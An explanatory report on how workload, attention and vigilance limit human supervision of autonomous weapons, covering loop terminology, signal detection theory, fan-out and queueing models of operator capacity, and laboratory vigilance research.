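# How workload and attention limit human supervision of autonomous weapons

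## What a person supervising an autonomous weapon has to do

A person supervising an autonomous weapon watches a system that can find and attack targets by itself, and steps in when something goes wrong. Armed forces have run air defence systems in roughly this way for decades, and the practice now extends to loitering munitions (small flying weapons that circle an area until they find something to strike) and to groups of vehicles under one operator. Officials often point to the supervisor when they argue that such weapons remain under human control. That argument depends partly on law and engineering, but also on how long the supervisor can attend to a screen, how much they can take in at once, and how quickly they can tell a machine's mistake from its normal operation. Psychologists and engineers have studied these limits since the 1940s, mostly in radar watchers, pilots and plant operators,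 and military researchers have taken most of their vocabulary from this work.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". To select is to identify a particular target or group of targets for attack, and to engage is to attack it. The definition does not require artificial intelligence. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the Israeli Harpy drone, which could detect and destroy enemy radars on its own from the early 1990s, arguably qualifies. A remotely piloted drone whose operator picks each target does not qualify, however advanced its electronics.

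Someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where, as the Turkish news outlet Anews explained in its coverage of treaty talks in Geneva. Any control after activation has to come from watching the weapon and being able to interrupt it.

### Approval before an attack, and the power to veto one

Military writers describe the person's role by its relation to a "loop", the cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target. A person in the loop must approve an attack before the weapon carries it out. A person on the loop supervises a weapon that acts unless they stop it. A person out of the loop cannot intervene. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches "in the loop" to the official American category "semi-autonomous" and "on the loop" to "operator-supervised" (or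 "human-supervised").

The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, works as a loitering munition and shows how approval operates. It can recognise and track targets by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. But Just Security, citing a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, reports that in practice the operator makes the final decision to engage or abort once the drone has found a potential target. The drone could run as an autonomous weapon, but its users have reportedly chosen to run it as a semi-autonomous one. If the operator is distracted and does nothing, the drone does not attack.

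When an air defence battery guards a base against a salvo of missiles, its radar detects objects and its computer classifies and ranks them. In automatic mode, the battery then launches interceptors by itself. The crew watch the screen and can halt an engagement. In the US Army's Patriot system, two soldiers in each control station do this work while a third handles communications. If these two do nothing because they are distracted or overlook an error, the battery fires, and its target may be a friendly aircraft.

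The label for a person's role matters less than what the weapon does if the person doesn't respond. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law writing for the Modern War Institute, imagines a Reaper drone that asks its operators to authorise a strike on a vehicle that will reach a residential area in fifteen seconds. The operators are still deliberating with three seconds left, and with one second left the drone attacks anyway, killing six noncombatants. The request for approval sounds like control in the loop, but because the drone could strike without an answer, the operators had only a veto and less than fifteen seconds to use it.

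Approval can also become outdated before a weapon strikes. American policy counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator has selected a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security describes a hypothetical swarm sent against a formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. Someone approved the attack, but it is doubtful that the approval covers whichever tanks the swarm now finds in the area.

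The balance between the two arrangements may be shifting towards the veto. Michael Horowitz (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy does not require a human in the loop, although people in Washington often cite such a rule. The US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to foresee "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The definitions could also change, since the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days.

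### Supervisory control and its four steps

The engineer Thomas Sheridan developed the general idea of supervisory control, though not specifically for weapons. It means overseeing a machine that does the task itself and stepping in occasionally to set goals, approve or correct. Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, described it as initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes in systems that otherwise run automatically. It falls between steering by hand and leaving the machine alone.

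*監視制御とは* ("What supervisory control is"; Inagaki, 2018) describes Sheridan's model, in which two computers stand between a person and the machinery being controlled. The person decides what should happen and instructs the first computer, which interprets the instruction and passes it to the second. The second computer is close to the machinery and continuously adjusts it. Signals about the machinery's state travel back the same way, and the first computer analyses them and presents them in a form the person can read.

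The supervisor of an autonomous weapon usually sees the battlefield only after the computer has processed it. If the software has classified a friendly aircraft as a missile, the screen shows a missile. To suspect an error, the supervisor needs another source of information or a good sense of how the software goes wrong.

Sheridan, in *Automation*, divides the supervisor's work into six functions: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. For an air defence crew, planning and programming take place largely before the attack, when officers decide what airspace to protect and which settings to load. Learning comes mostly afterwards. Monitoring, diagnosing and intervening fall inside the engagement, and they yield four steps that a supervisor must complete for the power to intervene to have any effect:

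1. Notice that something is wrong.
2. Understand what is wrong.
3. Decide whether to step in, and how.
4. Act in time.

This section splits Sheridan's "intervening" into two steps, deciding and acting, because people can fail at them separately. The operator in Trabucco's story noticed the request and apparently understood it, but ran out of time while deciding. Another operator might decide at once but then have to search for the right control. The time limit comes from the US Department of Defense, which defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed to let operators terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A correct decision made after the interceptor has hit does not meet this definition.

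The steps also build on one another. The chapter *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction* argues that the operator of an automatic system is mainly a monitor, who must first estimate the system's state and only then judge whether it needs human skill. *Supervisory Control Systems* (Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1983) adds that the operator's decisions can have very serious consequences, and that to perform well the operator must take in a lot of information quickly and make fairly complex inferences.

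Soldiers who do this work tend to worry about the second step. In *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators and asked them to rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission, with 8 as the most harmful. An incomplete understanding of how the system works averaged 6.9, followed by failure to put critical information together at 5.6. Attentional tunnelling, or fixing on one piece of information and neglecting the rest, averaged 4.8. Automation bias, the habit of accepting the machine's recommendations without critical thought, averaged only 3.0.

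These are opinions from a small group, and the low score for automation bias does not necessarily mean that it is rare, since people who accept a machine's advice uncritically have trouble noticing that they do. The warrant officers, who specialise in the system, worried more about automation bias than the other soldiers did. Drzymala and colleagues suspected that deeper knowledge of the system made the danger easier to see, but they had too few participants to test this.

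### Workload and situation awareness

Workload is the share of a person's mental capacity that a task takes up at a given moment. It depends on the person as well as the task, so monitoring the same screen may take all of a novice's attention but only part of an experienced operator's.

Too much workload harms supervision because people can examine only so many things at a time, and the rest must wait. Suppose a supervisor needs 20 seconds to check an alert and a new alert arrives every 15 seconds. After five minutes, 20 alerts have come in and the supervisor has dealt with 15. The most recent will wait more than a minute and a half before the supervisor looks at it, by which time an engagement in missile defence may well be over. People under this pressure check each item less carefully or skip some altogether, and both let errors through.

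Too little workload, or underload, also impairs supervision. A weapon may monitor an empty area for hours, and Trabucco observes that such a system is too slow to hold human attention. The supervisor's mind wanders, and their understanding of what the machine is doing goes out of date. When an alert comes, the supervisor must first update that understanding, which leaves less time to interpret the alert and decide what to do. Commanders might try to relieve boredom by giving an idle supervisor more weapons to watch, but if several of them need attention at once, the supervisor goes from underload to overload within moments.

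The technical name for this "picture" is situation awareness. In the standard account, by the engineer Mica Endsley, it has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what comes next. For the air defence crew, the first level is seeing a new track (the computer's record of a moving object) appear on the display. The second is realising that the track, which the computer has labelled as hostile, is a friendly aircraft returning to base. The third is foreseeing that the battery will fire on the aircraft within seconds unless somebody intervenes.

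A supervisor can see what is happening without understanding it or anticipating what will happen next. Drzymala and colleagues list insufficient mode awareness as one of eight problems, meaning that the operator loses track of what the system is doing and cannot anticipate what it will do next. Such an operator might see every track on the screen and still be surprised by a launch. Anticipation matters a great deal for a supervisor on the loop, because a person who recognises an attack only as it begins has little time to stop it.

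### Signal detection theory

Counting the errors people miss is not enough to measure how well they notice errors. Signal detection theory, which grew out of wartime and post-war work on radar, distinguishes four outcomes when a watcher must say "signal" or "no signal". The watcher can detect a signal, miss one, correctly report that there is none, or raise a false alarm. In supervising an autonomous weapon, the signal is a faulty engagement.

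| | Supervisor intervenes | Supervisor lets it proceed |
|---|---|---|
| **The engagement is faulty** | Hit | Miss |
| **The engagement is sound** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The theory treats each engagement as giving the supervisor some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Faulty engagements give more of it on average, but the evidence is noisy, so some sound engagements look suspicious and some faulty ones look fine. On a graph of how often each amount of evidence occurs, sound and faulty engagements form two overlapping bell curves. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the supervisor can tell the two kinds of engagement apart, measured as the distance between the curves' peaks in standard deviations (a measure of how widely each curve spreads). The criterion, written c, is the amount of evidence the supervisor needs before judging an engagement faulty, measured from the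 midpoint between the peaks. A supervisor with a higher c is more reluctant to make that judgment.

Both quantities follow from two observed rates, the proportion of faulty engagements the person stops (H) and the proportion of sound ones the person stops (F):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

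Suppose a supervisor watches 1,000 engagements, of which 100 are faulty. A real weapon would hopefully fail far less often, but the round number makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

| | d′ | c | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0 | 84 | 16 | 143 | 757 |
| Sensitivity falls | 1 | 0 | 69 | 31 | 278 | 622 |
| Criterion moves | 2 | 0.5 | 69 | 31 | 60 | 840 |

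Misses nearly double in both of the lower rows, from 16 to 31, so a commander needs the false alarms to distinguish the two cases. When sensitivity falls, the supervisor confuses sound and faulty engagements more often in both directions, and false alarms rise from 143 to 278. When the criterion moves, the supervisor can tell sound from faulty engagements as well as before but requires stronger evidence before judging one faulty, and false alarms drop to 60.

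Clearer displays or more rest might restore a supervisor's lost sensitivity, the ability to tell faulty engagements from sound ones. If the supervisor's criterion has shifted, so that they are more reluctant to interrupt, the remedy is to change what they believe about the machine or what happens to people who interrupt it. That reluctance may be reasonable for a crew under missile attack, because a false alarm means holding back an interceptor that the base needed, but it will still let more faulty engagements through.

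The theory is limited because it reduces the supervisor's work to one yes-or-no answer. It does not separate noticing from understanding or account for time. If a supervisor recognises a faulty engagement two seconds too late, after the missile has struck, that still counts as a correct detection.

### The question of meaningful control

Meaningful human control is the standard that a person must have real, not just formal, control over the use of force. The British organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013 and tied it to adequate information about the target and its surroundings, a positive human action to start the attack, and accountability for the result. Governments have not agreed on how much control is enough, and they use different wordings, such as "appropriate levels of human judgment" in US policy and "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in the United Nations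 draft text.

Trabucco doubts that supervision alone can meet the standard, because watching is not a positive action. She also argues that people exercise control earlier, when engineers set the bounds of a weapon's behaviour and planners decide where to use it. She has a point, since a weapon confined to an empty stretch of sea is much easier to supervise than one over a city. But engineers and planners work before the attack and cannot see the particular aircraft or vehicle that the weapon has wrongly chosen. When their precautions fail, the supervisor is often the last person who could stop the attack. This safeguard works only if a supervisor with the formal power to intervene is also able to notice, understand, decide and act in the time available.

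## Models that predict how many weapons one person can supervise

A supervisor who has time to notice, understand, decide and act for one weapon may not have enough time to do so for ten. Since the early 2000s, robotics researchers have tried to calculate how many machines one person can supervise. They worked mostly with search robots and simulated drones, and started from the idea that while one machine runs by itself, its operator can look after others.

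### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of vehicles one person can effectively control at once. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich derived it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a vehicle performs acceptably unattended. To measure it, a researcher picks an indicator of performance, such as the speed at which a robot approaches its goal, sets a minimum, and times how long the robot stays above that minimum after the operator turns away. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to bring the robot back to acceptable performance.

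A vehicle works alone for the neglect time (NT) and then occupies the operator for the interaction time (IT), over and over. The share of the operator's time that it takes up is

IT / (NT + IT)

A vehicle that takes up a tenth of the operator's time leaves room for nine more like it. Fan-out (FO) is therefore the inverse of that share:

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

Suppose a loitering munition can search for 18.5 minutes before it needs a decision, and each decision takes the operator 90 seconds. Each munition then takes up 1.5 minutes of a 20-minute cycle, or 7.5% of the operator's time, so fan-out is 13.3. With these invented numbers, one person can run 13 munitions, but the formula is generous because it assumes that each munition needs a decision just as the operator finishes with the previous one.

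Interaction time includes choosing which vehicle to attend to, working out its situation, planning what it should do next, and turning the plan into a command. Olsen and Goodrich suspected that working out the situation limits fan-out the most, however capable the robots become. If software picks the next vehicle, the operator still has to work out that vehicle's situation, and this could even take longer because the operator may not know why the software chose it.

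Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested the approach with people who steered simulated robots through mazes. They first measured neglect time in advance by letting a robot run until it got stuck. The figures were too high because, in actual use, people redirected robots early when they saw a dead end coming, or gave them short, easy goals because they didn't trust them with longer ones. Olsen and Wood therefore had to time how long the robots stayed active between commands in actual use. The same kind of robot, with the same controls, had a fan-out of 5.1 in mazes with an obstacle density of 35% and 9.1 at a density of 22%. A weapon's fan-out would presumably depend on its surroundings too, so a figure measured over open desert would be a poor estimate for a town.

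### Adding the time that vehicles spend waiting

The original formula assumes that vehicles never wait for their operator. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, objected that people solve complex problems one at a time, so a drone that needs help will often have to wait for it. They identified three sources of waiting. A drone waits while the operator thinks about its problem and enters a solution. It waits in a queue while the operator is busy with another drone. It also waits when the operator has lost situation awareness and doesn't realise that it needs help, which can last seconds or minutes.

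Interaction time already includes the waiting during the interaction. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added only the other two kinds, as a wait time (WT):

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

For the munitions above, an average wait of 90 seconds cuts fan-out from 13.3 to 7.2.

To see how much waiting matters in practice, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against enemy air defences. Nine were serving officers or officer cadets, though none had operated drones in service. The drones flew their planned routes by themselves, and the operators changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Three operators saw the schedule as a table of times, three saw it as a graphical timeline, and three had the timeline plus computer recommendations for relieving busy periods. For the last three, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed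 the action within 30 seconds, an on-the-loop arrangement called management by exception.

Including the time drones spent waiting for the operator lowered the predicted capacity by between 36% and 67%, depending on the software. The drop was 36% even under management by exception, where the computer did all the arming and firing and there should have been little to wait for. Operators' loss of situation awareness caused 63% of the waiting in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones. For instance, operators forgot to fire on a target and left the drone circling, or let a drone fly into a threat area without redirecting it. Operators who received computer recommendations had particular trouble because they became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones.

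These percentages are rough because three people used each version of the software, and Cummings and Mitchell warned against generalising from them. The 67% is also a difference between two calculated figures. Everyone in the experiment had four drones, so it could not show at what number performance broke down. The formula is also hard to apply to other numbers of drones, because waiting depends on the number of vehicles. Waits measured with four drones will probably underestimate the waits with ten, so predicting whether one person can manage ten requires a way to calculate how waiting grows.

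### The supervisor as a single server in a queue

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, treats the supervisor as a single server, like the only cashier in a shop, and the weapons' requests for decisions as the customers. Its central quantity is utilization, the fraction of an operator's time spent on tasks that demand action. In the munitions example, each weapon adds 0.075 to utilization. The original fan-out formula gives the number of weapons at which utilization reaches 1 and the operator has no idle time left. But Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once utilization passed 0.7.

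In the simplest model, requests arrive at random and the time each one takes also varies at random around its average. If ρ stands for utilization, the mean wait before the operator starts on a request is

mean wait = IT × ρ / (1 − ρ)

The table applies this to weapons that each need one decision from the supervisor every 20 minutes, with 90 seconds for each decision. The inputs are invented and don't describe any real weapon.

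| Weapons | Utilization | Mean wait before the operator starts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.9 minutes |
| 10 | 0.75 | 4.5 minutes |
| 13 | 0.975 | 58.5 minutes |

The wait is five times as long with ten weapons as with five, and 13 times as long with 13 weapons as with ten. With 14, requests arrive faster than the operator can answer them, and the line grows without end. The wait rises steeply because requests bunch together by chance and the operator needs idle time to catch up. With 13 weapons, the operator is busy 97.5% of the time and has almost no idle time.

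The 58.5-minute figure comes from an open-queue approximation, which assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate however many are already waiting. That roughly fits weapons that keep searching and raising new questions while earlier ones are unanswered. If each weapon instead stopped until it got its answer, the mean wait for 13 weapons would be under four minutes. Even in the open queue, the average would take days of continuous operation to reach 58.5 minutes, so the figure is not a forecast. The 4.5-minute wait for ten weapons is a more useful warning, because ten is well within the 13 that the fan-out formula allows and 4.5 minutes is a long time for a weapon that has found something to attack.

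### Refinements by Crandall and Cummings

*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) compared four published methods of predicting fan-out with the performance of 12 people who ran teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots. Teams of four to six did best, but none of the methods predicted this consistently.

The original formula's estimate rose almost in step with the size of the robot team used for the measurements. People with two robots had little to do and kept adjusting them, so neglect times were shorter than for people with eight. So neglect time depended partly on how busy the operator was, and was not a fixed property of the machine as in the formula. The version with wait times gave steadier estimates, but they were too low. Cummings and Mitchell had proposed that version as an upper limit, yet people exceeded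 it.

Crandall and Cummings concluded that a model also has to describe how well operators divide their attention. By their estimate, people picked the right robot to help less and less often as the team grew. In a later model, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, replaced the averages with four sets of probabilities, which they estimated from records of people at work:

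- how a vehicle's state changes while the operator attends to it
- how its state changes while the operator ignores it
- how long the operator takes to choose the next vehicle
- which vehicle the operator chooses

A computer simulates a mission thousands of times, drawing from these probabilities. The model can therefore represent bad luck and poor choices, which a formula built on averages leaves out.

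Crandall and colleagues tested their model on a search and rescue game with 64 participants. They built the model from the results of people who used the basic software, then predicted the results of people who had either an aid for finding things in images or vehicles that chose their own destinations unless the operator overruled them within 15 seconds. Most predictions fell within the statistical margin of error. One exception involved pairs of self-directing vehicles. The model predicted that this autonomy would reduce the number of vehicles lost, but losses were higher than predicted. Crandall and colleagues suggested that people may have trusted the vehicles too much, which the model cannot represent. They called this explanation unsubstantiated, and the difference could be chance. Still, a model that leaves out trust is likely to be too optimistic when a weapon becomes more autonomous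 and its supervisor relaxes.

Operators may take on more vehicles than they can handle. *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall and Cummings, 2008), the final report on the same project, reports that operators on average could not effectively manage more than six vehicles. Yet those who had eight typically sent more than six into the building in the first minute. In the last minute they hurried to get them out before the building blew up, and were often too late. If a commander asks a supervisor whether they can take on two more weapons, the supervisor may sincerely give the wrong answer.

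### Several operators sharing a fleet

An obvious remedy for one person's limited capacity is to add people. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo argued in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* that seeking the highest possible fan-out is a mistake, because the team may do better when nobody works at full capacity. In their experiment, 16 people working alone and 32 working in pairs searched a simulated area for bombs, or for bombs and mines.

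People in pairs each controlled over 35% fewer robots than people working alone. In the bombs-only task, pairs found 3.56 bombs per person, compared with 5 for people working alone. The difference was not statistically significant, but only eight people worked alone in that task, so this is weak evidence that the pairs did as well. In the task with mines, two people together found only slightly more mines than one person alone, which Whetten and colleagues attributed to the remaining mines being harder to find and less important. The clearer benefit of working in pairs was spare attention. Participants also had to answer questions from a simulated commander while they worked, and people in pairs answered 42% more of them and reported less mental effort and time pressure. Spare attention matters more than controlling another vehicle when a supervisor's job is to catch mistakes.

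Whetten and colleagues then used a computer simulation to test how an operator's spare capacity affects team performance. A single operator's team performed best when the operator kept about half of their capacity free and could return to robots before the robots got into difficulty. Two operators with five robots each outperformed one operator with ten, even after a 20% deduction for communication. The simulation assumes that operators start and stop attending to each robot at the ideal moment, which Whetten and colleagues called "a severe limitation". Its result also follows fairly directly from the assumption that extra attention always improves a robot's performance until that performance reaches a maximum.

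The queueing example supports the same conclusion without that assumption. With one operator supervising ten munitions, requests wait 4.5 minutes on average. Two operators with five munitions each would cut the average wait to 54 seconds. If either operator could answer any request, it would fall to about 15 seconds, because no request would wait for one operator while the other was idle. But sharing works this well only if operators can understand an unfamiliar weapon's situation as quickly as a familiar one's, and Olsen and Goodrich had good reason to think that understanding the situation takes the most time.

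### What happens when the models meet a weapon

All these calculations assume that vehicles work independently, so a problem with one doesn't make problems with the others more likely. This is often untrue of weapons. A missile salvo requires many decisions at once, and so does a software fault that misclassifies the same kind of aircraft on every screen. If ten decisions arrive together and each takes 90 seconds, the last one waits 13.5 minutes, even if the operator has been idle all day and utilization is close to zero. The models also assume that the operator deals with vehicles one by one, so they don't apply directly to swarms that a person commands as a group.

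The models also assume that the operator's task has a recognisable beginning. In the experiments, robots stopped at obstacles or reached their goals, and a warning or a visible halt marked the moment. A weapon that has chosen the wrong target may show no sign of trouble. Olsen and Goodrich illustrated the problem with a robot that scores well on the chosen indicator because it is making rapid progress towards its goal, although it is heading into a dead end. A munition flying efficiently towards a bus that it has classified as a military truck also scores well, and its neglect time hasn't run out. Cummings and Mitchell's third kind of waiting comes closest to covering this case, but they could measure it only because they knew which drones needed attention, and in combat nobody keeps such a record.

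The models also assume service times are known and generally treat shorter ones as better. Crandall and Cummings acknowledged in 2007 that a shorter interaction isn't always more efficient. They measured task servicing, such as whether the operator redirected the robot or collected the object. For a weapon, the service that matters is judging who is being attacked. The supervisor may have to study the imagery, compare it with another source, look for civilians nearby and ask someone who knows the area, and nobody could do all that in 90 seconds every time.

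The number of weapons one person can supervise falls sharply as decisions take longer. The next table keeps the rate at one decision per weapon every 20 minutes and varies only the time each decision takes, again using illustrative times.

| Time per decision | Fan-out | Most weapons with utilization at or below 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 13.3 | 9 |
| 5 minutes | 4 | 2 |
| 10 minutes | 2 | 1 |

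If each check takes five minutes, one person can supervise two weapons instead of nine, and if it takes ten minutes, only one. Designers could recover some of this capacity by building weapons that need fewer human decisions, or by confining them to areas where a quick look is enough. Better displays might also shorten the check.

The formula also rewards a supervisor for not checking. Someone who approves every request after five seconds has, on paper, a fan-out of 240.

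## Laboratory experiments on watching for long periods

A supervisor on the loop has to keep watching between a weapon's requests, time that the models of operator capacity count as free. People get worse at detecting infrequent signals the longer they watch. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement and have measured it since the 1940s, mostly with dull tasks that last between ten minutes and two hours.

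### Mackworth's clock test

In 1943, Britain's Royal Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025), he examined the operators' working conditions and then recreated them in a laboratory.

His clock test imitated the sweep of a radar. A pointer like a clock hand moved around a blank white face in small, regular steps, and observers had to report the occasional jump of twice the usual distance. During the two-hour session, their detection rate dropped steeply in the first half-hour and then kept falling more slowly. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* gives a different reason for the test, which was to select suitable people for radar work, and adds that even highly motivated people found it difficult to stay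 attentive for so long.

Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline, and found that a half-hour break, a telephone call during the session or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*). Urging observers to be especially attentive, as an officer might urge a crew, had no effect.

### How fast detection falls, and on which tasks

Later researchers have mostly found the same curve, steep at first and then flatter. If it holds for a weapons crew, cutting a watch from two hours to one would help less than cutting it from one hour to fifteen minutes. But the curve is a group average. Hemmerich and colleagues note that individuals rarely follow it, so a commander can't use it to predict when a particular soldier will become unreliable.

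Performance can also start to decline much sooner than in Mackworth's test. Nuechterlein and others found a decline within five minutes when observers had to pick out zeros in a stream of blurred digits (cited in McGarry, Neilson and colleagues, 2023, *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*). More generally, performance declines faster when the signal is faint or hard to tell from its surroundings.

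Two other features of the task affect how fast an observer's performance declines. One is the event rate, the number of things per minute that the observer has to judge, most of them harmless. The other is whether the task relies on memory. An observer can see directly that one of two lights is dimmer than the other, but to notice that both are slightly dimmer than usual, the observer has to remember their usual brightness. In the late 1970s, the psychologist Raja Parasuraman concluded from earlier studies that sensitivity, in the signal detection sense, fell only when the task combined a high event rate with a comparison from memory.

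He tested this with people who listened to sounds for 45 minutes, at 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Some listened for a tone hidden in noise, and others for a tone that was slightly louder than the rest. Sensitivity fell only among those who listened for the louder tone at the faster rate. But all four groups detected fewer signals as time went on, almost certainly because they became more reluctant to report one.

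Klein and Feltmate describe a later meta-analysis in which See and colleagues challenged Parasuraman's rule. It combined 42 studies from 1980 to 1992, with 138 experimental conditions in all. For each condition, See and colleagues divided the drop in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the session by a measure of the random variation in the scores. The average was 0.71, which can't be converted directly into a number of missed signals. Sensitivity dropped in the vast majority of conditions, including many where Parasuraman's rule predicted no drop. For slow tasks that involved physical changes such as brightness and needed no memory, the average was 0.91, though only seven conditions were of this kind. In comparable tasks that did need memory, it was 0.38 at slow rates and 0.72 at fast ones. Pace and memory demands therefore affect the size of the loss, but people can lose sensitivity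 even on slow tasks that need no memory.

Performance may decline more steeply on tasks that rely on memory partly because of the time people take to respond. In *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*, Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018) asked students to imagine they were air traffic controllers and watch pairs of coloured letters for 40 minutes. Of 1,200 pairs, 40 signalled a collision. One group only had to compare the two letters, while the other had to remember which combination was dangerous. The memory group's performance declined more steeply only when the researchers applied a response deadline in their analysis. Eye tracking showed that both groups became slower to move from one letter to the next and to respond. A weapons supervisor faces a real deadline, so the steeper decline is the relevant result for that job.

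It is less clear whether people's performance declines faster when they don't know where to look. Gartenberg and colleagues put the letters in unpredictable places, but had no comparison group with fixed positions. Parasuraman found that whether people's sensitivity fell did not depend on how many sources they watched.

A signal's duration may matter more. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that people show no decline in detecting signals that stay in view. A wrongly labelled aircraft may stay on an air defence screen for a minute or more, which gives the supervisor several chances to notice the error. But if the battery fires soon after classifying the aircraft, the supervisor has much less time than that to prevent the attack.

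### Competing explanations

Explaining the decrement remains a central problem after more than 75 years of research (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026, *Advances in vigilance research*). One theory is that watching is hard work and uses up mental resources faster than people can replace them. This is supported by evidence that people often decline faster on more demanding tasks, and that lack of sleep makes the decline worse. Another is that the task is monotonous and provides too little stimulation, so alertness falls and the mind wanders. In support of this theory, people report more stray thoughts as a session goes on, and they often do better when researchers make the task more varied or engaging.

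These theories make opposite predictions about giving a supervisor more to do. If watching exhausts people, extra work should speed up the decline in performance, and if it bores them, extra work should slow it. Both could be right at different levels of load. Hemmerich and colleagues cite an experiment in which performance declined under low and high load but held steady under intermediate load. Other researchers have not always reproduced this result, so it would be premature to recommend an ideal workload for weapons crews.

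Two newer theories assume that people don't run out of mental resources. In the resource-control account, the mind wanders by default and people gradually lose the ability to hold it to the task. In the opportunity-cost account, people unconsciously weigh the benefit of carrying on against the value of doing something else. If this account is correct, rewards should help, and they do, but only briefly.

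Researchers have also disagreed about what changes in the observer's judgement over a long watch. In the 1960s, Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that sensitivity stayed constant while people's criterion for reporting a signal became stricter. In the same period, Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell in a test where the signal was a brief pause in a steadily moving clock hand. Later results from See and colleagues supported a loss of sensitivity. More recent researchers have questioned this, partly because observers in many experiments raise very few false alarms, which makes sensitivity hard to estimate.

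Some apparent changes in judgement may come from people not looking. The supervisor in the earlier signal detection example stops 84% of faulty engagements and wrongly stops 16% of sound ones. If this supervisor stops paying attention a fifth of the time and otherwise judges as before, the two rates fall to 67% and 13%. The calculated sensitivity (d′) then drops from 2 to 1.6 and the criterion (c) rises from 0 to 0.35, wrongly suggesting that the supervisor has become less perceptive and more cautious.

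McCarley and Yamani used psychometric curves to separate the three causes. They plotted how often people reported a signal against its strength, which gives an S-shaped curve. A stricter criterion shifts the curve sideways, because people need a stronger signal before they report it. Lower sensitivity makes the curve less steep. Lapses of attention lower the top of the curve, because people who aren't attending miss even obvious signals. They found that all three contributed to the decrement, but according to Hemmerich and colleagues, later studies with the same method consistently found only the stricter criterion and the lapses.

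If lapses of attention cause much of the decline, clearer symbols on a weapons display will help less than designers might hope, because a supervisor who is thinking about something else will miss even a clear symbol.

### Hancock's objection

Peter Hancock, who studies how people work with machines, has argued that the vigilance decrement is partly "iatrogenic", a medical term for harm caused by treatment. Experimenters make people watch something meaningless at a pace they didn't choose, then measure how well they do it. Hancock thinks that being made to do this causes the decline, and that researchers have mistaken the decline for a basic limit of attention.

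Some evidence supports his view. People do better on vigilance tasks when they control the pace. The stakes may matter as well. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) studied experts who examine mammograms, and Hemmerich and colleagues report that these experts' sensitivity did not fall with time.

Hemmerich and colleagues reply that similar failures occur outside the laboratory. Drivers of automated cars get worse at detecting critical events, even in realistic conditions, and researchers have seen the same decline in surveillance and military monitoring. Mackworth found that urging had no effect, which also suggests that people can't simply choose to stay attentive. Hancock could answer that urging is another form of imposition.

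Hancock is probably right that laboratory results exaggerate the decline in some jobs. But if Hancock's explanation is correct, weapons crews should show the decline too, because a military watch is also imposed. Soldiers work to a roster, at a pace set by the enemy, and can't stop when they are bored. A weapons supervisor may also wait hours for anything to judge, whereas a mammogram reader has to judge every image.

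### Does the effect survive in realistic work?

Supervisors usually have other things to do while they watch. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (Rann and Almor, 2025) reports two experiments with 123 participants in total. Participants pressed a pedal for every letter except X that appeared on one screen, while steering a cursor to follow a moving target on another. Each session lasted about 12 minutes, and the letters came one, two or four seconds apart.

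In the first experiment, people who did both tasks at once responded correctly to about 98% of the letters that needed a response. This rate did not decline, but they responded more and more slowly. At the one-second and four-second intervals, they became better at not responding to X and then worse again, while at two seconds their performance on X stayed about the same. Rann and Almor suggest that the middle pace may have kept people alert without overloading them.

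The experiment is an imperfect model of a weapons watch. The participants were students, the session was short, and four letters in five needed a response, whereas a supervisor may have to intervene once in thousands of engagements. Rare errors also cause additional problems. Still, the slowing suggests that detection rate alone is not enough to judge a supervisor, because someone who notices every bad engagement, but a little later each time, will eventually notice one too late to stop it.

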